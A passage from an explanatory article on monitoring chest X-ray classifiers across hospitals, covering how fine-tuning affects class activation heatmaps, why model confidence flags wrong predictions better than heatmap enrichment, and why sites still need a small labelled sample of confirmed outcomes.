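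After fine-tuning, a hospital can test additivity by checking that the mean of the full map plus b equals the score. If it doesn't, the software has probably combined a map from one version of the classifier with a score from another.

### What applies to a fine-tuned model

Nobody trained the two networks further on records from Stanford or Hanoi after their training at NIH, so the study measured the effect of a new hospital and not of local fine-tuning.

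The class activation identity still holds exactly after fine-tuning, because its proof applies to any weights. A site that fine-tunes such a network gets a new map and a new score, related in the same way as before. The site still needs to check its thresholds, because fine-tuning changes the scores they apply to.

The limit of 0.011 does not carry over to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning could make the location of the heat more or less informative about errors. No published study seems to have measured this. The reversal in Hanoi is a reason for caution, since a change of hospital alone invalidated the detector's weight for enrichment, and an update changes the model as well. A site that wants to use heatmaps to find errors should recalibrate the detector on held-out local labels after each update.

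The study also leaves open whether other kinds of explanation warn of wrong predictions. A low concept score or a contradictory written reason might reveal errors that a heatmap doesn't, but testing this would require comparing each one with the model's confidence.

### Why keep explanation monitors, and what to pair them with

The main argument for monitoring explanations is that true labels often arrive late. Google Cloud notes that in fraud detection and credit lending they may take days, weeks or months, so its engineers monitor inputs and attributions in the meantime. The heatmaps in the NIH study couldn't show which predictions were wrong, but they did shift between hospitals, so the study doesn't undermine this use.

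Attributions can also help locate a fault. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. The recorded values rise about ninefold, and lactate's attributions jump with them. An input monitor would also detect the change, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, the attributions show which of the changed inputs affect the predictions. Google Cloud's documentation lists changes in data sources, record formats and upstream models among the common causes of such shifts.

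For individual patients, low confidence is a better warning of a wrong prediction than low enrichment, though a modest one. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the flags, the share of wrong flags fell by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%, and at NIH doing so was slightly worse than keeping every flag. Confidence also has to be checked, because an update can distort it without affecting the ranking or the heatmaps, as the silent calibration failures in the pathology benchmark showed.

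An explanation monitor also needs an input monitor to catch changes like the background links that Szandala and Raczkowski's main measure missed. The input monitor will raise more false alarms, and the attributions can help staff decide which ones to investigate first. Staff still need labels even if they add a second monitor based on the model's outputs, such as the stream-based change detector of Haug and colleagues, because none of these monitors can detect a change in the outcomes alone.

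The most valuable addition is therefore a small, regular sample of patients with confirmed outcomes. By checking 100 flags a month, the hospital could estimate the share that are wrong to within about 10 percentage points. Checking flags would not reveal missed cases, so the hospital also needs some patients who are known to have the condition. Ten patients with oedema would have been enough to expose the failure at Stanford, because a network with the earlier sensitivity of 0.424 would have had only a 0.4% chance of missing all ten. The hospital could also use these patients to choose a new threshold, which it could not do with unlabelled heatmaps.
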